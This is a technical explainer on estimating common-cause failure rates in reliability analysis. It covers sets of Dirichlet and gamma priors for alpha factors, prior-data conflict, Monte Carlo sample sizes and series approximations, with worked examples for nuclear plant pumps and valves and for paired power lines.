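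This follows from the formulas for the bounds. If the data contain only m single failures, the upper bound for a joint multiplicity k is s_max U_k/(m + s_max), which is half of U_k when m = s_max. If they contain only m joint failures, the lower bound on α_1 is s_min L_1/(m + s_min), which is half of L_1 when m = s_min.

Troffaes and colleagues suggest that it should take 10 single failures but only 1 joint failure to change someone's mind. In their view, someone who expects 95 percent of failure events to be single and then sees a joint failure straight away should quickly lose confidence in that expectation. Single failures are expected, so it should take more of them.

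An analyst can check the answers by working out what else they imply. Suppose s_min is 1, s_max is 10, and the prior mean of α_2 lies between 0 and 0.030. If the first event observed were a double failure, the posterior mean of α_2 would lie between 0.09 and 0.52. An analyst who finds this range too wide or too narrow can change s_min or s_max.

The answer of 10 is harder to defend for complete failures than for joint failures in general. Ten single failures in a row have a probability of 60 percent if 5 percent of failure events are joint and 78 percent if 2.5 percent are, so they are modest evidence for the lower share. The probability of seeing no quadruple failure in ten events is 95 percent if α_4 is 0.005 and 98 percent if it is 0.0025, so seeing none is hardly a reason to halve the estimate of α_4.

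An engineer asked only about quadruple failures might reasonably want to see about 100 single failures first. That number is close to the weight of 98 in Atwood's constrained prior for α_4 alone. But the method uses the same range of s for every multiplicity, so the engineer has to give one answer that covers double, triple and quadruple failures.

### When the data disagree with the prior

A range for s also makes the bounds wider when the data contradict the prior. With a single prior, the result may not reflect such a conflict, as an example in *Robust Bayesian Reliability for Complex Systems under Prior-Data Conflict* (Walter and Coolen, 2016) shows. An expert expects a type of component to last nine weeks on average, and the analyst gives this opinion the weight of two observations. Two components then fail after one and two weeks. The updated estimate is 6.4 weeks, with less uncertainty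 than before. The updated distribution would be almost the same if the expert had expected seven weeks and the components had failed after six and seven weeks, although those data would have confirmed the opinion.

The same thing happens with alpha factors if s is fixed. The distance between the bounds is then s(U_k − L_k)/(N + s), whatever the data show. With a range for s, Walter and Coolen (2016), in *Sets of Priors Reflecting Prior-Data Conflict and Agreement*, divide the distance for a proportion into two parts, which in the notation used here are

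s_max (U_k − L_k)/(N + s_max) + d × N(s_max − s_min)/[(N + s_min)(N + s_max)].

Here d is the distance from the observed fraction n_k/N to the nearest value between L_k and U_k. If the observed fraction is within the prior range, d is zero and both bounds use s_max. If it is outside, the bound nearer to the data uses s_min, which gives the prior less weight and moves that bound closer to the observed fraction.

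Suppose the prior mean of α_2 is between 0 and 0.030. With one double failure among 36 events, the observed fraction is 0.028, and the bounds on the posterior mean are 0.022 and 0.028. With nine double failures, the observed fraction is 0.25. Fixing s at 10 would then give bounds of 0.196 and 0.202, which are no further apart than before. Letting s range from 1 to 10 gives 0.196 and 0.244, about seven times as far apart. The wider bounds would give an analyst reason to investigate why this system has so many double failures.

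The formula measures how far the observed fraction is from the prior range, but not how surprising that distance is. If the prior mean for α_4 is exactly 0.005 and there are no quadruple failures, d is 0.005, and the entire distance between the bounds of 0.00014 and 0.00109 comes from the conflict term. But the data don't really conflict with the prior, because a record with no quadruple failures is likely if α_4 is 0.005. The bounds differ only because they come from priors that are weighted differently against the data.

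If the prior means are exact, the bounds can also be misleadingly close together when there are no data. For example, the turbine-driven auxiliary feedwater pumps at US plants had no failures to start in the period covered. With the industry mean of 0.0205 as the prior mean, both bounds on α_2 would be 0.0205 for any range of s. Only a range of prior means can represent uncertainty in this case.

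Walter and Coolen have since proposed a more complicated set of priors for proportions, which they call boat-shaped. Its bounds move apart when the data and prior conflict, and move closer together than usual when the two agree especially well. For alpha factors, this set would apply most directly to groups of two components.

### How robust the bounds are

The bounds on α_4 cover only a narrow choice of priors, although Troffaes and colleagues describe their approach as robust. The upper bound of 0.00109 is exactly Kelly and Atwood's estimate, because the set uses their prior means and its largest s equals their weight of 10. Every other prior in the set gives a lower value. The uniform prior's estimate is far outside the bounds, though that prior is easy to reject. The US industry prior gives 0.0018, which is also outside them.

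The table shows how the bounds on α_4 change with the set:

| Set of priors | Lowest α_4 | Highest α_4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prior mean 0.005, s from 1 to 10 | 0.00014 | 0.0011 |
| Prior mean 0.005, s from 1 to 20 | 0.00014 | 0.0018 |
| Prior mean 0.005, s from 1 to 98 | 0.00014 | 0.0037 |
| Prior mean from 0 to 0.050, s from 1 to 10 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Any prior mean, s = 2 | 0 | 0.053 |

The fourth set may be the most useful. It keeps the expectation that 5 percent of failure events are joint, but lets any share of those, from none to all, be complete failures. Its wide bounds are appropriate because only one of the 36 events was a joint failure. They also include the pooled US value of 0.0025, which the set with a prior mean of 0.005 and s from 1 to 10 excludes.

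Cattaneo (2013) objects in *On the Robustness of Imprecise Probability Methods* that the choice of a set of priors is itself an assumption, and that a conclusion is robust only if small changes in the assumptions do not change it much. In one of Cattaneo's examples, six of seven trials succeed, and someone has to bet for or against success on the next trial at odds of 4 to 1. A Bayesian with Jeffreys' prior bets on success, and one with a uniform prior bets on failure. Walley's model does not remove the disagreement, because a cautious person who compares the worst expected result of each bet chooses success with s = 1 and failure with s = 2.

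This objection is strongest for zero counts. As long as s_max is small compared with the number of events, doubling it nearly doubles the upper bound on α_4. The analyst no longer has to choose a single weight but still has to choose the largest one, which has almost the same effect on the upper bound. Unlike a single estimate, the set does show how much the answer varies among its priors.

The bounds are the lowest and highest posterior means, not a credible interval, which would contain the true value with a stated probability. If α_4 were really 0.005, no record of 36 events would give bounds that contain it. A record without a quadruple failure would give bounds of 0.00014 and 0.00109, and a record with one or more would give bounds above 0.02.

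Troffaes and colleagues leave credible intervals to later work, but for a single alpha factor, an analyst can calculate them from the beta distribution that each prior produces. With s = 10, the posterior for α_4 is Beta(0.05, 45.95), which has a mean of 0.0011 and a 95th percentile of about 0.006. With s = 1, the 95th percentile is about 1 in 2 million. These percentiles differ by a factor of about 10,000, although the highest and lowest means differ only by a factor of eight. The prior with s = 1 is thus an extreme example of a prior that has a low weight but still amounts to a strong assumption.

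### Making decisions with an interval

Walter and Coolen describe two ways to interpret a set of results. A robust Bayesian uses the set as a check and goes back to a single prior if the conclusion does not depend much on the choice of prior. In the theory of imprecise probability, the set is the result, and its size shows how much the analyst knows.

In both cases, a decision is easy if every prior in the set supports it. For the four pumps in the earlier examples, the bounds on α_4 correspond to a probability between about 1 in 1.9 million and 1 in 240,000 that all four fail on a demand. If the plant needs this probability to be below 1 in 100,000, every prior in the set agrees that it is. If the limit is 1 in a million, the priors disagree, and the decision-maker needs a further rule. Cattaneo discusses several:

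- *Γ-maximin* chooses the option whose worst expected result is best.
- *The Hurwicz criterion* uses a weighted average of each option's best and worst expected results.
- *E-admissibility* keeps every option that is best under at least one prior in the set.
- *Interval dominance* rejects an option only if its best expected result is worse than the worst expected result of another option.

E-admissibility and interval dominance can leave several options open, which correctly shows that the data do not determine the best one. But someone must still decide whether to install another pump at the plant. Cattaneo points out that a Bayesian can also include "undecided" among the options, so the ability to withhold judgement is not an advantage unique to sets of priors.

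For safety equipment, the cautious rule is to use the highest failure probability. In this example, that gives the same answer as Kelly and Atwood's single prior, so the extra calculation would not change the decision. The lower bound helps in judging whether an expensive improvement might be unnecessary.

More data could also appear to settle the matter, but mainly because all the priors in the set assume that complete failures are rare. After about 150 more single failures and no joint ones, even the highest estimate for the four pumps would be below 1 in a million. The 95 percent upper bound on α_4 from the data alone would still be 0.016, more than 60 times the highest posterior mean. A decision-maker should therefore ask for the result with a wider set of priors before relying on agreement within the current one.

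### Later work on power lines

*A Robust Data Driven Approach to Quantifying Common-Cause Failure in Power Networks* (Troffaes and Blake, 2013) applies the method to two power circuits, in an example based on a real case in north-east England. The circuits differ in length and equipment, so Troffaes and Blake give each its own failure rate. For the alpha factors, they use 38 failure events from a group of 11 similar circuits nearby, including the two under study. Of these events, 14 (37 percent) were double failures. As the prior mean, they use the average for a much larger group of circuits, about 18 percent.

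In this case, the local data conflict with the wider average, in which 18 percent of events are double failures. If the true local share were also 18 percent, the chance of at least 14 double failures in 38 events would be only about 1 in 200. With s from 0 to 15, the bounds on the local share are 0.315 and 0.368, both far above the wider average, so the local data dominate for every prior in the set. Troffaes and Blake combine these bounds with the circuits' failure rates and expect a double failure every four or five years. They leave open how the analysis would affect decisions, such as when to replace equipment.

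*Using imprecise continuous time Markov chains for assessing the reliability* (Troffaes, Gledhill and colleagues, 2015) turns bounds on failure rates into quantities that a network operator can use. It takes the bounds from an earlier example with fictional but realistic data, and adds an expert's judgement that repairs take 6 to 12 hours. Over ten years, customers should expect 1.9 to 2.4 complete outages, lasting 5.7 to 14.4 hours in total. Most of the uncertainty about the total duration comes from the repair times, so better repair records would narrow it more than better data on joint failures.

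Neither application tests the method on a record without joint failures, the problem that makes the choice of prior so important for nuclear plants. With only two lines, a double failure is a complete failure, and both records contain several. The pumps and valves in the US database often have no joint failures, and for these the bounds would depend much more on the prior means and on s_max.

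## Combining the two estimates into a joint failure rate

The conversion formula has the form q_k = g_k q_t, where g_k depends only on the alpha factors. g_k is the fraction of a component's failures that involve one particular set of k components and no others. An analyst with distributions for q_t and the alpha factors still has to work out the uncertainty in q_k.

The four pumps from the earlier examples each fail to start once in 1,000 demands, and this time that rate is estimated from 100 recorded failures. For the alpha factors, the analyst uses the US industry prior for groups of four, which Ma and Kvarfordt list with parameters of 90.7, 1.26, 0.402 and 0.231 imaginary events. These parameters give α_4 the distribution Beta(0.231, 92.3).

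### Simulation

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeats the calculation many times with random inputs:

1. Draw a value of Q_t from its distribution.
2. Draw a complete set of alpha factors from the Dirichlet distribution, so that they add up to 1.
3. Put both into the conversion formula and store the resulting Q_4.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, then take the mean and percentiles of the stored values.

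For the four pumps, the mean is about 9.4 complete failures per million demands. The median is about 1.4 per million and the 95th percentile is about 47, so a minority of high draws accounts for most of the mean.

Such a lopsided distribution needs many draws. Deng (2018), in *Sampling Size Issue in PRA Uncertainty Analysis*, derives the number from the relative standard deviation r, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

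n ≥ 4z²r²/w².

Here w is the full width of the confidence interval around the simulated mean, as a fraction of that mean, and z is 1.645 for 90 percent confidence. With w at 2 percent, about 270 draws are enough for Q_t alone, but Q_4 needs about 110,000. High percentiles usually need more draws than the mean. For a similarly wide distribution, Deng calculates that the mean needs 170,000 draws and the 95th percentile needs 236,900.

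If several components share one uncertain failure rate, the simulation must use the same draw for all of them. In Deng's example, two pumps of the same type must run for 24 hours, and their shared failure rate is very uncertain. Squaring the mean failure probability for one pump gives a probability of 0.019 per million that both fail independently. The correct mean is 0.058 per million, three times as high, because a high failure rate would affect both pumps. Risk analysts call this the state-of-knowledge correlation.

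The same correlation has a much larger effect on the probability that two groups both fail completely. Suppose an accident requires the complete failure of two separate groups of four identical pumps. If both groups have the same unknown α_4 and Q_t, the mean probability of this is about five times the product of the two groups' means. Drawing the parameters separately for each group would give only the product. If the groups contain different equipment and share only a prior, their true alpha factors may differ, and the correct multiple is between one and five.

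### Series expansion

Troffaes and colleagues calculate the mean without simulation. They know of no simple exact formula for it, because the alpha factors appear in the denominator of g_k as well as the numerator. But the denominator, Σ jα_j, equals 1 + x, where

x = α_2 + 2α_3 + 3α_4

for a group of four. This x is the average number of additional components that fail per event, and it is usually small. The fraction 1/(1 + x) can therefore be replaced by the start of the series 1 − x + x² − x³ + …, which leaves only products of alpha factors. Under a Dirichlet distribution, these have simple means. With parameters a_k that add up to A, for instance,

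E(α_2α_4) = a_2a_4/[A(A + 1)] and E(α_4²) = a_4(a_4 + 1)/[A(A + 1)].

For the four pumps, leaving out x gives a mean Q_4 of 9.98 per million. Including the term in x lowers this to 9.37, and adding the term in x² raises it to 9.42. The series does not converge when x is 1 or more, which has a tiny probability under the Dirichlet distribution. Troffaes and colleagues show that it is still safe to stop early, because the error is never larger than the mean of the first term left out. After the x² term, the error is less than 0.01 per million.

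The earlier example used the mean alpha factors in the formula and got 9.7 per million, about 3 percent too high. The result is too high because a high α_4 also raises the denominator, which slightly limits its effect on Q_4. This error is too small to matter for most purposes.

### Why more component data hardly help

If the two factors are independent, their relative standard deviations r_1 and r_2 combine as

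r² = (1 + r_1²)(1 + r_2²) − 1.

A component failure rate based on 100 failures has a relative standard deviation of 10 percent. The relative standard deviation is about 207 percent for α_4 with the US prior, and about 208 percent for the product of the two. Ten times as many component failures would reduce the component failure rate's relative standard deviation to 3 percent, but the product's only to 207 percent.

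The full formula, including the denominator, gives slightly lower values for the joint failures:

| Pumps in the set that fails | Relative standard deviation of Q_k with 100 component failures | With 1,000 component failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 5% |
| 2 | 87% | 86% |
| 3 | 154% | 153% |
| 4 | 201% | 200% |

Extra component data improve the estimated rate of single failures but barely improve the estimated rates of multiple failures. Even if the component failure rate were based on only one failure, its relative standard deviation would be about 100 percent, half that of α_4.

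More failure events without a complete failure do not reduce the relative standard deviation of α_4 either. They lower its mean and upper percentiles, which may be enough for a decision, but the relative standard deviation stays near 208 percent because it depends almost entirely on the number of complete failures, real and imaginary, which is still 0.231. One real complete failure would reduce it to about 90 percent, and ten would reduce it to about 31 percent. If one failure event in 400 is complete, it would take roughly 4,000 events to observe ten complete failures.

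### Real counts for valves

The figure of 100 failures is invented, but *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives real counts for US plants from 2006 to 2020. The last column of the table below combines the distributions from that report with the US prior for α_4.

| Valve and type of failure | Failures | Relative standard deviation from the count alone | From the published distribution | For Q_4 |
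|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air-operated, fails to open | 50 | 14% | 14% | 202% |
| Motor-operated, fails to open | 190 | 7% | 63% | 245% |
| Air-operated, fails to close | 27 | 19% | 125% | 344% |

Motor-operated valves had 190 failures to open in 593,626 demands. The published distribution for their failure rate is at least as wide as one based on about 2.5 failures, because it includes differences between plants. It would be very narrow if the valves were equally reliable at every plant. Ma and colleagues used empirical Bayes to estimate these differences from the plants' separate records. The mean is 343 failures per million demands, which gives about 3.2 failures of all four valves in a group per million demands.

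More industry-wide data would not narrow this distribution much, because the plants would still differ from one another. Data on failures and demands at the plant in question would narrow it. With enough of these data, the relative standard deviation of Q_4 would fall from 245 to 200 percent for motor-operated valves and from 344 to 200 percent for air-operated valves that fail to close. Collecting component data at a single plant can therefore be worthwhile, although α_4 remains the larger source of uncertainty.

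For air-operated valves that fail to open, Ma and colleagues used Jeffreys' prior with the pooled industry count. This leaves out differences between plants, so the narrow distribution does not prove that plants differ less in this respect. They use this method when empirical Bayes gives no result or an extremely wide distribution. Equipment whose reliability seems to vary most between plants can therefore have one of the narrowest distributions.

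The first edition of these industry averages, from 2007, often used wide distributions for component failure rates. Deng takes the failure rate of a running pump from that edition. Its distribution carries only as much information as half a failure, and its relative standard deviation is 141 percent. For a joint failure of two such pumps, the relative standard deviation rises only to 160 percent. Most of the uncertainty comes from the component failure rate, because the fraction of joint failures has a relative standard deviation of only about 43 percent.

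Ma and colleagues report that later editions abandoned the method behind the widest distributions because it made the core damage frequency too uncertain. That alone is a weak reason, since a result can really be that uncertain. Having dozens or hundreds of recorded failures is a much better reason to use a narrower distribution.

### Failures that appear in both records

The calculations so far treat q_t and the alpha factors as independent, as do Troffaes and colleagues, who call this the usual assumption. But in the US data, a joint failure can affect both estimates.

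A joint failure should count in the estimates of both q_t and the alpha factors, because q_t includes joint failures. Leaving joint failures out of q_t would lower Q_t by about 5 percent for the four pumps. However, an additional joint failure raises both q_t and the joint alpha factors, so chance errors in the two estimates partly reinforce each other.

Troffaes and colleagues give an example in which this matters, using realistic but invented numbers. Two identical power lines supply a group of customers, who lose power only when both lines fail. In 12 years, eight failure events disabled one line and three disabled both. There were therefore 8 + 2 × 3 = 14 line failures in 24 line-years, so q_t is 0.583 per year. Leaving out the joint failures would give only 0.333.

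The 14 line failures also contain less information than 14 independent ones, because six of them came in pairs. If events of each multiplicity follow a Poisson process, the number of events of size k has a variance equal to its mean. Each such event adds k failures, so it contributes k to the mean of the total and k² to the variance. The variance of the total therefore exceeds the Poisson value by the factor

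Σ k²α_k / Σ kα_k.

For the power lines, this ratio is (8 + 4 × 3)/(8 + 2 × 3) = 20/14, or 1.43. The relative standard deviation of q_t is 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for a Poisson count of 14, so the 14 failures estimate q_t about as precisely as ten independent failures would. For the four pumps, the correction raises the relative standard deviation only from 10 to 10.4 percent.

Both estimates come from the same 12 years, so we can check the uncertainty of their product directly. The rate of double failures is 3/12 = 0.25 per year, with a relative standard deviation of 58 percent because it rests on a count of three. Multiplying g_2 and q_t as if they were independent, and treating the 14 failures as a Poisson count, gives 47 percent. Correcting for the failures that occurred in pairs raises this to 50 percent. The rest of the gap comes from the correlation between g_2 and q_t.

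For the pumps, the same correlation would change the variance of Q_4 by only about 1 percent, even if both estimates came from one record, because complete failures are so rare that they hardly affect Q_t. Assuming independence is therefore a good approximation for most nuclear equipment, but a poor one where a quarter of all failure events are joint.

### Records that do not match

A more serious error can occur when the two records describe different equipment, periods or types of failure. This error shifts the whole distribution of q_k and cannot be detected from the simulation output.

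The US estimates for motor-driven pumps had a mismatch of this kind. The component failure data covered only centrifugal pumps, but the rules for selecting common-cause events did not include this restriction until Ma and Kvarfordt added it in the 2020 update. The two sets of data now cover the same years, but the prior for the alpha factors still includes older events.

US failure counts give an idea of how much this could matter. For failures on demand, the ratio of joint to independent failures was about a third lower in 2006–2020 than in 1997–2015, the period whose data the prior is based on. Combining the old ratio with the new component failure rate would make the joint failure rate about 50 percent too high. Updating the prior with recent events corrects part of this error, but only a small part in categories with few failures.

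Types of failure are also easy to mix up. For air-operated valves, one published table lists mean probabilities of 304 per million demands for failing to open and 558 per million for failing to open or close. If the valves only have to open, using the second figure raises the estimated joint failure probability by 84 percent. Mismatched assumptions about testing can also distort the result, as in Degonish's diesel generator example.

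For relief valves, Ma and colleagues now use only failures during real demands, because these are more representative than tests of how the valves perform in place. An analyst who combines the resulting estimate with alpha factors from failures found in tests assumes that joint failures make up the same share of failures in tests as in real demands. This may be true, but the analyst cannot confirm it from the component data.

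### Sets of priors for the component failure rate

A set of priors can also represent uncertainty about q_t. Troffaes and colleagues use gamma priors with a mean v between v_L and v_U and a weight u, measured in years of imaginary observation. After M failures in time T, the bounds on the posterior mean are

(M + uv_L)/(T + u) and (M + uv_U)/(T + u).

The analyst can choose u by estimating how many years without a failure it would take to halve the lower bound. If it would take three years, u is 3. Troffaes and colleagues allow a range for u, as they do for s, but consider a single value sufficient in most cases because component records seldom contain zero failures.

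Walley's model needs no limits on the prior means of the alpha factors, but the analyst cannot drop the limits on v, because a failure rate has no natural maximum. If v could be arbitrarily large, the upper bound on q_t would be infinite no matter how much data the analyst had.

The lower bound on q_k is the lower bound on g_k times the lower bound on q_t, and the upper bound is calculated the same way. This again assumes the two factors are independent. The bounds on q_t come directly from the formulas above, while those on g_k require a numerical search over the allowed values of s and the prior means.

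### The two power lines

For the prior on q_t, Troffaes and colleagues take national statistics that put the failure rate of similar lines within 50 percent of 0.35 per year, or between 0.175 and 0.525. With u = 3, the bounds are

(14 + 3 × 0.175)/27 = 0.538 and (14 + 3 × 0.525)/27 = 0.577.

Nationally, between 10 and 20 percent of failure events are double. With s from 1 to 4, the posterior mean of α_2 lies between 0.227 and 0.267. For two lines, g_2 is 2α_2/(1 + α_2), and stopping the series after the fourth power gives bounds of 0.360 and 0.410, with an error of at most 0.006. Troffaes and colleagues widen both bounds by this error and multiply:

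- lower bound: (0.360 − 0.006) × 0.538 = 0.190
- upper bound: (0.410 + 0.006) × 0.577 = 0.240

The customers should therefore expect to lose power between 0.19 and 0.24 times a year, or about once every four to five years. The bounds are slightly wider than necessary. A series that stops after an even power always overestimates g_2, so the upper bound did not need to be raised. Without the approximation, the range is 0.193 to 0.235.

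The alpha factors contribute more to this range than the component failure rate does. The upper bound on g_2 is 14 percent above the lower bound, compared with 7 percent for q_t. The imbalance is much greater for the system with four components and 36 failure events, where the highest estimate of α_4 was eight times the lowest.

### Why the observed rate lies outside the bounds

The lines had three double failures in 12 years, or 0.25 per year, which is above the upper bound even though the range is meant to be cautious. This happens because every prior in the set has a mean below the observed values, both for line failures (0.583 per year) and for the share that are double failures (27 percent). Each posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the observed value, so the posterior means are also below the observed values.

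For single failures, the two influences work in opposite directions. The national statistics reduce the estimated failure rate but increase the share of failures that are single. The observed rate of 8/24 = 0.333 per line per year lies between the bounds of 0.318 and 0.373.

The prior explains less than half of the gap between 0.25 and the upper bound of 0.235, because putting the highest posterior means of q_t and α_2 into the formula would give 0.243. The rest comes from averaging over the uncertainty in α_2. Because g_2 rises less steeply as α_2 increases, its average is lower than its value at the average α_2.

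This reduction remains in the result because Troffaes and colleagues' method assumes that g_2 and q_t are independent. An additional double failure raises both, so the mean of their product should be higher than the product of their means. The method leaves out this difference, so even if the priors had no weight, it would give 0.241 double failures a year instead of 0.25.

An analyst with records for the whole pair of lines could avoid the problem by using the event rate Λ instead of q_t. For two lines, the rate of double failures is α_2Λ, and Λ separates exactly from the alpha factors. With 11 events observed in 12 years and the same bounds on α_2, the result is 0.21 to 0.24. This range still excludes 0.25, but now only because of the national statistics on double failures.

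These ranges are not credible intervals. Three double failures in 12 years give a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.65 per year, or one power cut every 1.5 to 15 years.
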